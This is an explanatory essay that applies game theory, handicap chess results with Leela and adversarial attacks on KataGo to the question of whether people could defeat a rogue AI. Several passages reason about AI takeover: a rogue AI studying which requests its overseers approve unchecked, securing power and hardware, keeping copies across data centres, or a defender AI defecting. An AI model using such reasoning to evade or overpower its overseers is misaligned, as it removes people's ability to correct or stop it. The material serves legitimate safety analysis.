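An opponent who doesn't know the machine's design can work it out. Makarov (2020) counts n^(2n+1) × 2^n possible machines with n states for this game in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, which is 128 when n is 2. The opponent can list all 128 and, in each round, show the coin that most of the machines still on the list would show. Whenever this guess is wrong, at least half of the machines on the list predicted the wrong coin, and the opponent crosses them off. The list can halve only seven times before one machine is left, so the opponent loses at most seven rounds. Against a machine with 1,000 states, an opponent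 using the same method loses fewer than 21,000 rounds, however long the game lasts.

No computer could write out the list for 1,000 states, but the stronger player doesn't need it. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang give a program that beats every finite automaton at matching pennies. The number of rounds it needs grows only as a fixed power of the number of states.

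Gilboa and Samet (1989) proved in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* that in any repeated zero-sum game, an unlimited player has a strategy that drives the long-run average payoff of any finite automaton, the weaker player, down to its security level. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee against any opponent.

The security level depends on whether the weaker player may randomise. If the player must choose either heads or tails (a pure strategy), the worst case is that the opponent matches the choice, so the security level is −1. If the player may randomise (a mixed strategy) and shows heads with probability p, the average payoff is 1 − 2p against heads and 2p − 1 against tails. The lower of these two payoffs is highest when p is 1/2, where both are 0, so the security level is 0.

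Gilboa and Samet's theorem uses the pure version. With the mixed version, it would hardly need a proof, since an unlimited player can hold any opponent to an average of 0 by tossing a coin. Ben-Porath and Neyman both state that their corresponding results concern pure strategies.

The theorem does not apply to a player who can randomise during the game. According to *The IMP game* (2016), the best play in repeated matching pennies is to choose 50/50 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. Any opponent, however intelligent, then wins half the rounds on average. A machine that can toss a coin needs only one state to do this, and Neyman calls the theory of two-player zero-sum games between such machines "trivial and not of much interest". Randomising still helps a weak player, because one state and a coin guarantee a better result than a million states without a coin.

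However, the coin has to be truly unpredictable. Most programs get their "random" numbers from a fixed calculation that starts from a stored number, so in this theory they count as deterministic machines. The opponent must also not see the result of each toss before choosing. A system that broke into the device and read each toss would win every round, even if the coin was fair.

Randomising also cannot remove a disadvantage built into the rules of the game. If a guard can watch only one of ten doors and a burglar needs only one, a guard who chooses a door at random catches the burglar 10% of the time. A predictable guard would never catch a burglar who had studied the rounds, so randomising helps a lot, but the burglar still gets in 90% of the time.

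### How much more memory brings an advantage

Every real system has finite memory, so it helps to know how much more memory the stronger side needs to gain an advantage. Ben-Porath studied games between a machine with n states and a larger one with m states. Each side could choose its machine at random before the game, but the machines themselves were deterministic.

He proved that the larger machine gains almost nothing unless m grows exponentially with n. The exact condition is that m is at least n and that

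ln(m)/n → 0 as n → ∞.

When this is true, the average payoff the smaller side can guarantee approaches the mixed security level, which is 0 in matching pennies. A rival with n^100 states satisfies the condition, because 100 × ln(n)/n shrinks to zero as n grows, but a rival with 2^n states does not, because ln(2^n)/n is 0.69 for every n.

To defend itself, the smaller side tosses a coin n times before the game and builds a machine that shows the n results in order, over and over. A rival that remembered the whole sequence could win every round from the second pass on, but to remember it, the rival needs a different state for each of the 2^n possible sequences. With far fewer states, it begins each pass with little information about what comes next.

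Suppose the sequence has 1,000 tosses and the rival has a million states. From any given starting state, the chance that the rival guesses 600 or more tosses correctly in one pass is below 1 in 400 million. The chance that it could do so from at least one of its million states is therefore below 1 in 400. So the rival will almost certainly win less than 60% of the rounds, however long the game lasts, and the smaller machine will lose less than 0.2 per round on average.

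A large enough rival does win. Ben-Porath proved that it can hold the smaller machine to the pure security level if m is at least n times the number of different n-state machines. Later work found that far fewer states are enough. Makarov showed that in matching pennies a machine with 2^n states, multiplied by some fixed power of n, can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that no machine much smaller than 2^n can. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, looked at the average payoff near this threshold and found no sudden jump:

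| States in the larger machine | Smaller machine's average payoff when n is large |
|---|---|
| n^100 | close to 0 |
| 1.999^n | close to −1, but strictly above it |
| 2.001^n | approaches −1 |

An exponential advantage looks much smaller when measured in computer memory. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2^1,000 possible settings but takes up only 125 bytes, so any phone could record the sequence of 1,000 tosses and replay it. To hold off a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the smaller side would need a sequence of well over 100 billion tosses, which would fill about 16 gigabytes. Under Ben-Porath's theorem, a stored secret therefore protects a system only if the secret is much longer than the rival's memory, or if the contest ends before the secret repeats.

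### Chicken and the tyranny of the weak

The subtitle of Gilboa and Samet's paper is "The Tyranny of the Weak", which refers to games that are not zero-sum. One such game is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can yield or dare. In this table the machine's payoff comes first:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
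| **Machine dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The weaker side uses a machine with a single state, which always dares. A clever opponent soon discovers this and from then on yields every round, because yielding earns it 2 and daring earns it 0. The machine then earns 7 per round, while the opponent earns only the 2 it could have guaranteed without knowing anything about the machine.

The opponent could try to make the machine change its behavior by daring 100 times in a row. The opponent would lose 200 and the machine 700, but the machine has only one state, so it would carry on as before. The same punishment might work against a driver who could learn.

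Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every machine it could face. Roughly, the player finds out how the machine works and then plays the best reply. But an engineer who expects this can choose a machine to which the best reply is surrender. They call this "blackmail".

Their result covers only connected machines, which can get from any state to any other. The shop in the earlier example is not connected, because it can never return to giving credit. Fortnow and Whang call a machine "vengeful" if it may punish an opponent forever for an early move. One such machine might punish yielding in the first round and another might punish daring, so no first move is safe against both. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a grace period, requiring the unlimited player to do as well as possible only after some number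 of opening rounds, even though it may by then have provoked permanent punishment.

The economist Thomas Schelling had made the underlying point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a bargainer who cannot back down may get more than one who can. In one of his examples, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house signs an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it. The bet works only if the buyer cannot cancel it and the seller knows about it in time. In repeated Chicken, the machine's fixed design meets the first condition, and the opponent's skill at learning meets the second.

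So the machine wins at Chicken because it is rigid, and its small memory helps only by making it so. A forgetful driver who could reconsider in every round would lose this advantage. A highly capable system could gain it by irrevocably handing control to a simple program, and might find this easier than a government would, since voters and ministers can change their minds. Schelling's argument therefore favours whichever side can visibly bind itself first, whether that side is human or AI, weak or strong.

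The engineer also has to be right about the opponent's payoffs. If the opponent valued a crash at 3 instead of 0, it would dare every time, and the machine would earn nothing. People threatening an AI system could easily make this mistake. For example, a system with copies elsewhere might care much less about losing one data centre than its owners would.

### Games that one side can end

These theorems are about averages over infinitely many rounds, so early losses do not affect the result, though in a real conflict those losses alone might decide the outcome.

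Learning can take a very long time in games where the machine can reward its opponent. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma that betrays its opponent until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent keeps betraying it. The opponent earns at most 1 per round before finding the sequence and 4 per round afterwards. If the sequence is 20 moves long, the machine needs just 21 states. However the opponent searches, it will miss some 20-move sequence in its first million moves. This delay doesn't change the opponent's average over an endless series, but at one move a day, a million moves would take more than 2,700 years. In matching pennies, the machine cannot hide a reward like this, because an opponent who predicts it correctly wins 1 whichever side of the coin it shows.

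Elimination changes the results more drastically. If the weaker player is destroyed by losing one round of matching pennies, while the stronger can lose any number, choosing by a fair coin flip gives the weaker player only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds, even though its average payoff in each round is still zero.

But the stronger player may be unable to risk a loss. The method for identifying a two-state machine can involve seven losses, so an AI system that people would shut down after its first failed attack couldn't use it. Such a system would have to learn about its opponents in safer ways, by watching them during ordinary work, reading their plans or simulating them. The theorems don't establish how well it could do this, which depends on its capability and its access to information.

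Blackmail also becomes riskier if a crash ends the game for good. In ordinary repeated Chicken, the opponent can test the machine by daring once, and it loses only 2 if the threat is real. When a crash is final, it has to judge from other evidence whether the machine would really dare. In a single round, if the opponent thinks the machine is bluffing and will yield with probability p, it expects 7p from daring. It gets 2 from giving way, assuming that even a bluffer would take the road when unopposed. Daring is therefore better for the opponent whenever p is above 2/7, or about 29%. If it thinks the threat is 70% likely to be real, p is 30%, so it dares, and if its estimate is accurate there is a 70% chance of a crash.

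The opponent may also be able to remove the machine from the road. Imagine that this costs 100 once and that the opponent then earns 7 per round with the road to itself. Against the machine that always dares, removal raises its income from 2 to 7, so it pays for itself in 20 rounds. Against a machine that yields as long as its opponent yields, the opponent already earns 6, and removal takes 100 rounds to pay off. The most aggressive machine does best when its opponent is stuck in the game, but it also gives the opponent the strongest reason to get rid of it. (Both sides might still prefer a bargain to a fight.)

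### Racing to commit first

If the side that binds itself first gets 7 and the other gets 2, both have a reason to hurry. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that such a race could be disastrous for advanced AI systems. He is concerned with agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to a credible threat because a crash would be worse, and it knows that similar agents will give way to its own threats.

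Committing early also leaves less time to think. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up in a war neither wanted.

A side is first in such a race if its opponent learns of its commitment before making their own, even if the opponent acts earlier by the clock. An AI system that could predict its opponent perfectly might work out that the opponent was going to dare, and then yield. This is another case of the tyranny of the weak, resulting from prediction instead of repeated play.

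Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that a sensible agent would not give in so easily. If another player demanded $6 of a $10 pot they had to split, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then earn slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by demanding more than a fair half.

The same policy works in Chicken if both players regard 6 as the fair payoff. Against a machine that always dares, the opponent yields slightly less than 6/7 of the time, so the machine averages slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 per round. The opponent's own average falls from 2 to about 1.7, and once the machine is in use, the opponent gets nothing in return for that loss. The policy is therefore itself a commitment, worthwhile only if engineers know about it in advance and build a less aggressive machine as a result. It also depends on some agreement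 about what is fair, which the two systems in Kokotajlo's example lack. Yudkowsky later agreed that there was a basic problem here that he did not know how to resolve.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that a superintelligence could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the proposal could stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

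Conditional commitments are more promising in theory. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a model by Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In Chicken, both players could submit the program "yield if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise dare". Both would then yield and earn 6. If one player switched to a program that always dares, the other player's program would also dare, and the resulting crash would leave the switcher with 0, so neither player gains by switching.

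*A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, proves that conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome of a two-player game in which each side gets at least its security level. In Chicken, these outcomes include payoffs of 6 for each side, as well as 7 for one side and 2 for the other, and the theorem does not determine which outcome the players will reach. Each side must also be able to verify what the other has committed to. People cannot yet verify a neural network's commitments, and an AI system would have trouble verifying the promises of a government that might lose the next election.

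## How far extra resources make up for less skill

A side that cannot make a believable threat may still win because it has more resources. Nobody has measured how far this holds in a conflict with an AI system, but chess players have used extra resources to offset differences in skill for centuries. A strong player facing a much weaker one often gives odds, which means starting the game with a piece missing. If the two then win equally often, the extra piece makes up for the difference in skill.

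Chess players usually compare handicaps by counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A full army, excluding the king, is worth 39 points.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. The amateur can't expect to win, so Miles sees no point in discussing the details of the fight. In 2023 a writer known as titotal answered with an experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal played the engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. If both sides had equal armies, the Elo formula would give titotal about one point in 1.3 million games. The handicap games went very differently:

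| Stockfish starts without | Points of material, titotal to Stockfish | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| a queen | 39 to 30 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| two bishops | 39 to 33 | about half the games won |
| a rook | 39 to 34 | 1 win in roughly 50 games |
| a knight | 39 to 36 | no wins in a few games |

With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish by protecting every piece, avoiding complicated tactics and exchanging pieces whenever possible. At first titotal had 30% more material. If each side lost both bishops and both knights, the totals would fall to 27 and 18 points, and titotal would have 50% more. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces left for setting traps.

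An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although standard piece values put them only one point apart. The rook starts in a corner and often does nothing until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material. Other slow resources may also be worth little, such as an army that needs a month to mobilise against an attack that takes a day.

The value of an extra piece also depends on the skill of the player who has it. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a much stronger player, even when he played without his queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is close to international master, the title below grandmaster. He estimates about 600 for a player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because weak players so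 often give pieces away by mistake.

The queen games led titotal to conclude that a task becomes too difficult for any intelligence once the disadvantage is large enough. With enough resources, a less intelligent AI that people can control might therefore beat a much more intelligent rogue one. The experiment did not show how much would be enough, as titotal acknowledged.

A few dozen games by one amateur cannot support exact figures. A bigger problem is that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test, because its developers built it to win from the normal starting position and it chooses each move assuming the opponent will make the best reply.

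### Engines that expect mistakes

A chess engine that assumes its opponent will always reply perfectly can choose the move with the lower chance of winning. Suppose the engine is a queen down and has two possible moves. The quiet move leads to a long defeat, with a 10% chance that the opponent will blunder along the way and lose. The other move sets a trap. It loses at once to one reply, but the opponent has only a 40% chance of finding that reply, and every other reply loses for the opponent. The trap therefore wins 60% of the time. Because the engine assumes perfect replies, it calculates that both moves lose and plays the quiet one, since that defeat takes longer.

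Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free chess engine developed by volunteers, would have played worse with more computing power in the handicap games it began offering online. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that when Leela searched too deeply, it chose the move that would last longest against the engine Stockfish. The project therefore limited it to about 20,000 positions per move when it played without a knight and 800 when it played without a queen.

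Leela's ordinary search explores lines of play one after another and increasingly favours the moves that have worked best so far for each side, so the simulated opponent keeps improving as the search goes on. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) stops the opponent from improving after a set number of visits to a position, while the search for the engine's own moves continues as before. For example, if the limit is ten visits and the opponent fell for a trap on six of them, it will keep falling for the trap 60% of the time on later visits, however badly that turns out. The engine can then look far ahead while still allowing for human mistakes.

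Joshi tested both versions without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary search got worse as the number of positions rose from 800 to 20,000, while Joshi's kept improving. After the project adopted Joshi's search, its handicap engines gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

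The volunteers also trained new neural networks, the part of Leela that evaluates positions and suggests moves. In each training game, one network plays with a piece missing against another that imitates human players. The two never swap sides, so the new network learns both how to play with a handicap and how people are likely to reply. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, even though it started from a strong existing network.

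The resulting engines avoid the even exchanges that were the key to titotal's success. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by 9 points to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

### Results against strong players

By December 2024, Leela was performing at a rating between 2,000 and 2,700 without a queen, depending on how much time its opponents had, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). An extra queen had been plenty for titotal against Stockfish, but it would probably not have been enough against this engine. Leela's best-known matches were against much stronger players:

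| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Points, human to Leela | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 4.5 to 9.5 | 32% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s per move | 2 to 14 | 12.5% |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s per move | 4.5 to 9.5 | 32% |
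| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | 9 to 22 | 29% |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s per move | 20 to 14 | 59% |

Navara and Liang are both grandmasters and had almost the same rating. Between their matches against Leela, the Leela Chess Zero project replaced an ordinary network with one trained for handicap play. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) attributes Leela's improvement to this change. Both matches were short, but later results also suggest that the change helped.

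Nakamura is one of the best players in the world at blitz, a form of chess that gives each player only a few minutes. With an extra knight, he won his first game, then drew two and lost 13 of the next 15. He still did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025) reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela, without a win. With an extra rook, Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven. He had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

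The Jerusalem match is better evidence about careful play, since the players had hours to think and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela played without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, while running on home computers and playing up to 12 games at once on one of them. Leela scored 71% of the points against players with an average rating of 2,166. By the Elo formula, a player rated about 2,321 would score the same. Even without a rook, Leela was therefore playing roughly at the level of a FIDE Master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2,300.

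Lichess, the website that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy score of up to 100% by comparing their moves with Stockfish's analysis. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. With only five human wins, 97% is not a precise threshold, but it suggests that even a player with an extra rook has little room for error against this engine. The winners succeeded much as titotal had, by simplifying the position until the extra material decided the game.

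In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player who could score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela. Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent without a knight, a difference of six points of material. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, according to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), so the organisers gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, who is rated over 2,700 at blitz, won the prize. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

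Players who wanted only to avoid losing had an easier task. Leela often accepts a draw by repetition when it is far behind, because its settings treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50%. In a reply to Kaufman, an amateur named Pablo Ignacio Restrepo reported five draws and nine losses in 14 blitz games with an extra rook. In two of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. A side that only needs to avoid losing can sometimes do so with much less skill than it would need to win.

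### Thinking time and who chooses to play

In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected to the challenge because he thought blitz proves little when it is so easy to overlook something in a few minutes. Kaufman replied that Leela's ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games.

The rook games confirm that extra time helps Leela's opponents. Leela performed at about 2,909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at 2,321 in the slower Jerusalem games, nearly 600 points lower. It moved quickly in both settings, so only its opponents had more time. Leela wins by creating complications that lead its opponents into mistakes. A master can usually work out the complications given time, so an extra hour prevents many of these mistakes. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games Leela would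 be evenly matched with opponents rated about 2,400 if it started without a rook and 2,600 if it started without a knight. People who had to respond to an AI system's attack within minutes would be closer to the position of Leela's blitz opponents.

By December 2025, Leela's handicap engines had played more than a million games online. That is a lot of data, but the players chose when to start and stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that consistent winners tend to move on or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing try again. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. One user played more than a thousand of the games in one group. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* offers a guess that these effects raised the estimates of Leela's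 strength by a couple of hundred points.

The Jerusalem match avoided most of these effects because the players had agreed to a schedule and had money at stake. It may even have understated Leela's strength, since 12 of the 17 players with an extra rook were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do.

### Positions that no intelligence can win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem people solve. If it played chess with only a king and pawns, he argues, even a casual player could beat it by exchanging pieces until nothing was left. In the strategy game StarCraft, a great human player could probably beat it with a 30-second head start. Hoel also describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation. He compares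 this to starting StarCraft with one worker on a map covered with enemy bases, and argues that no strategy can win it consistently.

Hoel is right that such positions exist. It is hard to tell whether a particular conflict is one of them, because a position can be lost against perfect play and still be winnable against people. In Leela's queen-for-knight games, for example, its security level is almost certainly a loss, since a perfect opponent would beat it every time. Graham Laight observed in the discussion of the challenge that Leela could not win or even draw unless its human opponent blundered. It still took most of the points from some very strong players because they blundered.

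Hoel's conclusion therefore requires an advantage so large that people would win despite their mistakes. A full army against a king and pawns is probably large enough. But experts have misjudged how large an advantage is needed. According to Leela Chess Zero, the answer to whether a master with an extra rook could beat the best engine in a slow game was for decades "an obvious 'yes'", but after Jerusalem it is no longer certain. Hoel's StarCraft figure is a guess, and nobody has tested the game of Conquer the World.

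He also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it could not even predict next week's weather. One reader replied that the AI would not need a forecast if its plan worked in any weather. Another thought, much as Karnofsky does, that people might first hand so much over to AI that they would be the ones who could not win.

### Where chess is a poor guide

Some differences between chess and a real conflict favour the more capable side. People might not know that an AI system was preparing to fight them, whereas chess players know they are playing. A side that is better at research might also develop a weapon or hacking method for which its opponent has no defence, while a chess player can't invent a new piece.

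Chess pieces also never change sides, whereas people can take bribes or believe lies, and an AI system built to defend them might turn out to have the wrong objective. A defection does more harm than losing the same resource, because the opponent gains it. If titotal's queen had joined Stockfish at the start, the material would have gone from 39 against 30 to 30 against 39. This is a serious problem for the idea of giving a less intelligent AI enough resources to beat a rogue one, because the more people gave it, the more they would lose if it defected.

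A chess player controls every piece, but the resources that people would bring to a conflict belong to rival governments, companies and individuals, who may disagree about whether there is a threat at all. Their combined wealth may therefore help them much less than its size suggests.

Other differences favour people. Leela's opponents cannot win by unplugging it, but an AI system in a data centre depends on people for power, cooling and replacement hardware, and they could cut these off. They could do this without outthinking the system, if they recognised the danger before the system had secured power and hardware elsewhere.

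Leela also trained on at least 100,000 games from the kind of position it would later face, and its developers could correct its settings after each bad result. A rogue AI that people would shut down after one failed attempt could practice only against simulated people. Leela also practiced against simulated people, but they had learned from large collections of human games, and there is no comparable record of people fighting an AI. An AI that had worked among people for years would have better data for such a simulation, including how quickly they investigate alarms and which requests they approve without checking.

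## Whether a specialised system can defeat a more capable general one

Leela did much better against grandmasters after its developers trained it specifically for handicap games. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun makes a much stronger claim for specialisation, that a machine "designed solely" to neutralise a dangerous one would win every time.

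This claim combines three advantages that need not go together. The defender has as much computing power as its target, and it has a single purpose, so it can spend all that power on one task. It also has a known target. LeCun does not list this as a condition, but the word "designed" implies it, since engineers can hardly design a machine to defeat something they know nothing about. A locksmith who practises on one model of lock has both a single purpose and a known target. If the owner fits a different lock, the locksmith still has a single purpose, but much of the practice is wasted.

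Zador's version required less, because his "protector robots" would not have to win every fight. Their only goal would be to stop other robots from killing people, and they would be at least as well armed as those robots. They would work mainly by making an attack riskier. But if the coffee robot saw a 50% chance that people would switch it off, the protectors would have to stop more than half of its attacks to deter it.

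### A specialist that beats a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good test of part of LeCun's claim. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, a Go program, plays better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Russell, who had argued against LeCun in 2019, was one of the researchers.

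KataGo learned by playing against itself, and when it looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo that did not learn from their defeats. To look ahead, the adversary used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

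Their first adversary needed 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was using. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

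The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version and produced an adversary that used a different method, with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game they analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, and the researchers thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move.

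The attack also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary searched only 600 positions per move. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also let KataGo search a billion possibilities in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

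Yet the adversary is a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, it earned a ranking of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Under the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo would still rate it about 620 points stronger than KataGo.

The formula fails because wins can run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A system's record against ordinary opponents therefore may not predict how it will do against an opponent designed to exploit its mistakes. The adversary's win is the best evidence for LeCun's claim, because it used far less computing power than his claim allows.

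However, KataGo is also a specialist that can only play Go. The experiment compares two Go programs, one trained to beat a single opponent and the other trained to play well against anyone. A more general system might have noticed the trap by reasoning about it differently, as people do.

### People who copied the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

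People have much less of a chance against KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone advantage. He lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. His win in the second was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the third by 11.5 points. Pelrine and Shin faced different versions of KataGo, so their handicaps are not directly comparable, but knowing a specific weakness was clearly worth many stones.

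People also applied the attack more widely than the adversary could. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players used the same idea to beat both, as well as FineArt, whose code is not public. The adversary discovered the weakness, but people understood it well enough to adapt the attack to new opponents. A bounded system might therefore help people most by finding a rival's weaknesses for them, rather than by competing alone.

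### When the target adapts

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A version from May 2023 then won all 50 games against the adversary while searching just 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when KataGo searched 100,000.

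Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would work. They trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo, which had trained more from ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to resist it. Finally, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and some people suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings.

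All three defences failed against new adversaries:

| Defence | Attack | Positions the defended program searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
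| Nine-round arms race | ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary that found this attack used 6% as much computation as KataGo's training. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5%, but its success rate fell to 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move.

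The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, KataGo usually beat every adversary it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues found that training it to resist any fixed attack took little computation, and that finding the attacks had taken 18 times as much. The attacker still had the advantage because it needed only one variation that KataGo had not encountered in training, and the variations looked much alike to a person. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, compares the process to the arms race in cybersecurity.

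*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the weakness further by combining the two kinds of network, which cut the ring attack's success from about 70% to 24%. However, the test used 24 games from the original study, so it does not show how the combined network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of games, but a retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time.

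### Whether a defender would get enough practice

In LeCun's plan, the defending machine would play the adversary's role and the dangerous AI would play KataGo's. The Go results are encouraging for the defender if it can practise against a copy of its target. An AI company could arrange this for a model it had trained, because it could run as many copies as it liked. If the model later escaped with its network unchanged, the defender would already have found some of its weaknesses.

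The adversary's poor results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that a system someone else had trained would be a harder target. Even versions of KataGo had different weaknesses. An attack that worked well against the latest version also worked against one from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against an earlier one. If a dangerous AI retrained itself after escaping, it might unintentionally remove the weakness that the defender had prepared to exploit.

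A capable target could also adapt on purpose. KataGo could lose the same way repeatedly because its network did not change between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that future Go programs could update themselves while an opponent is looking for a weakness, but they did not test this. Against such a target, a practised attack might work only once. That could be enough to disable a system running in one place, but not one with copies elsewhere.

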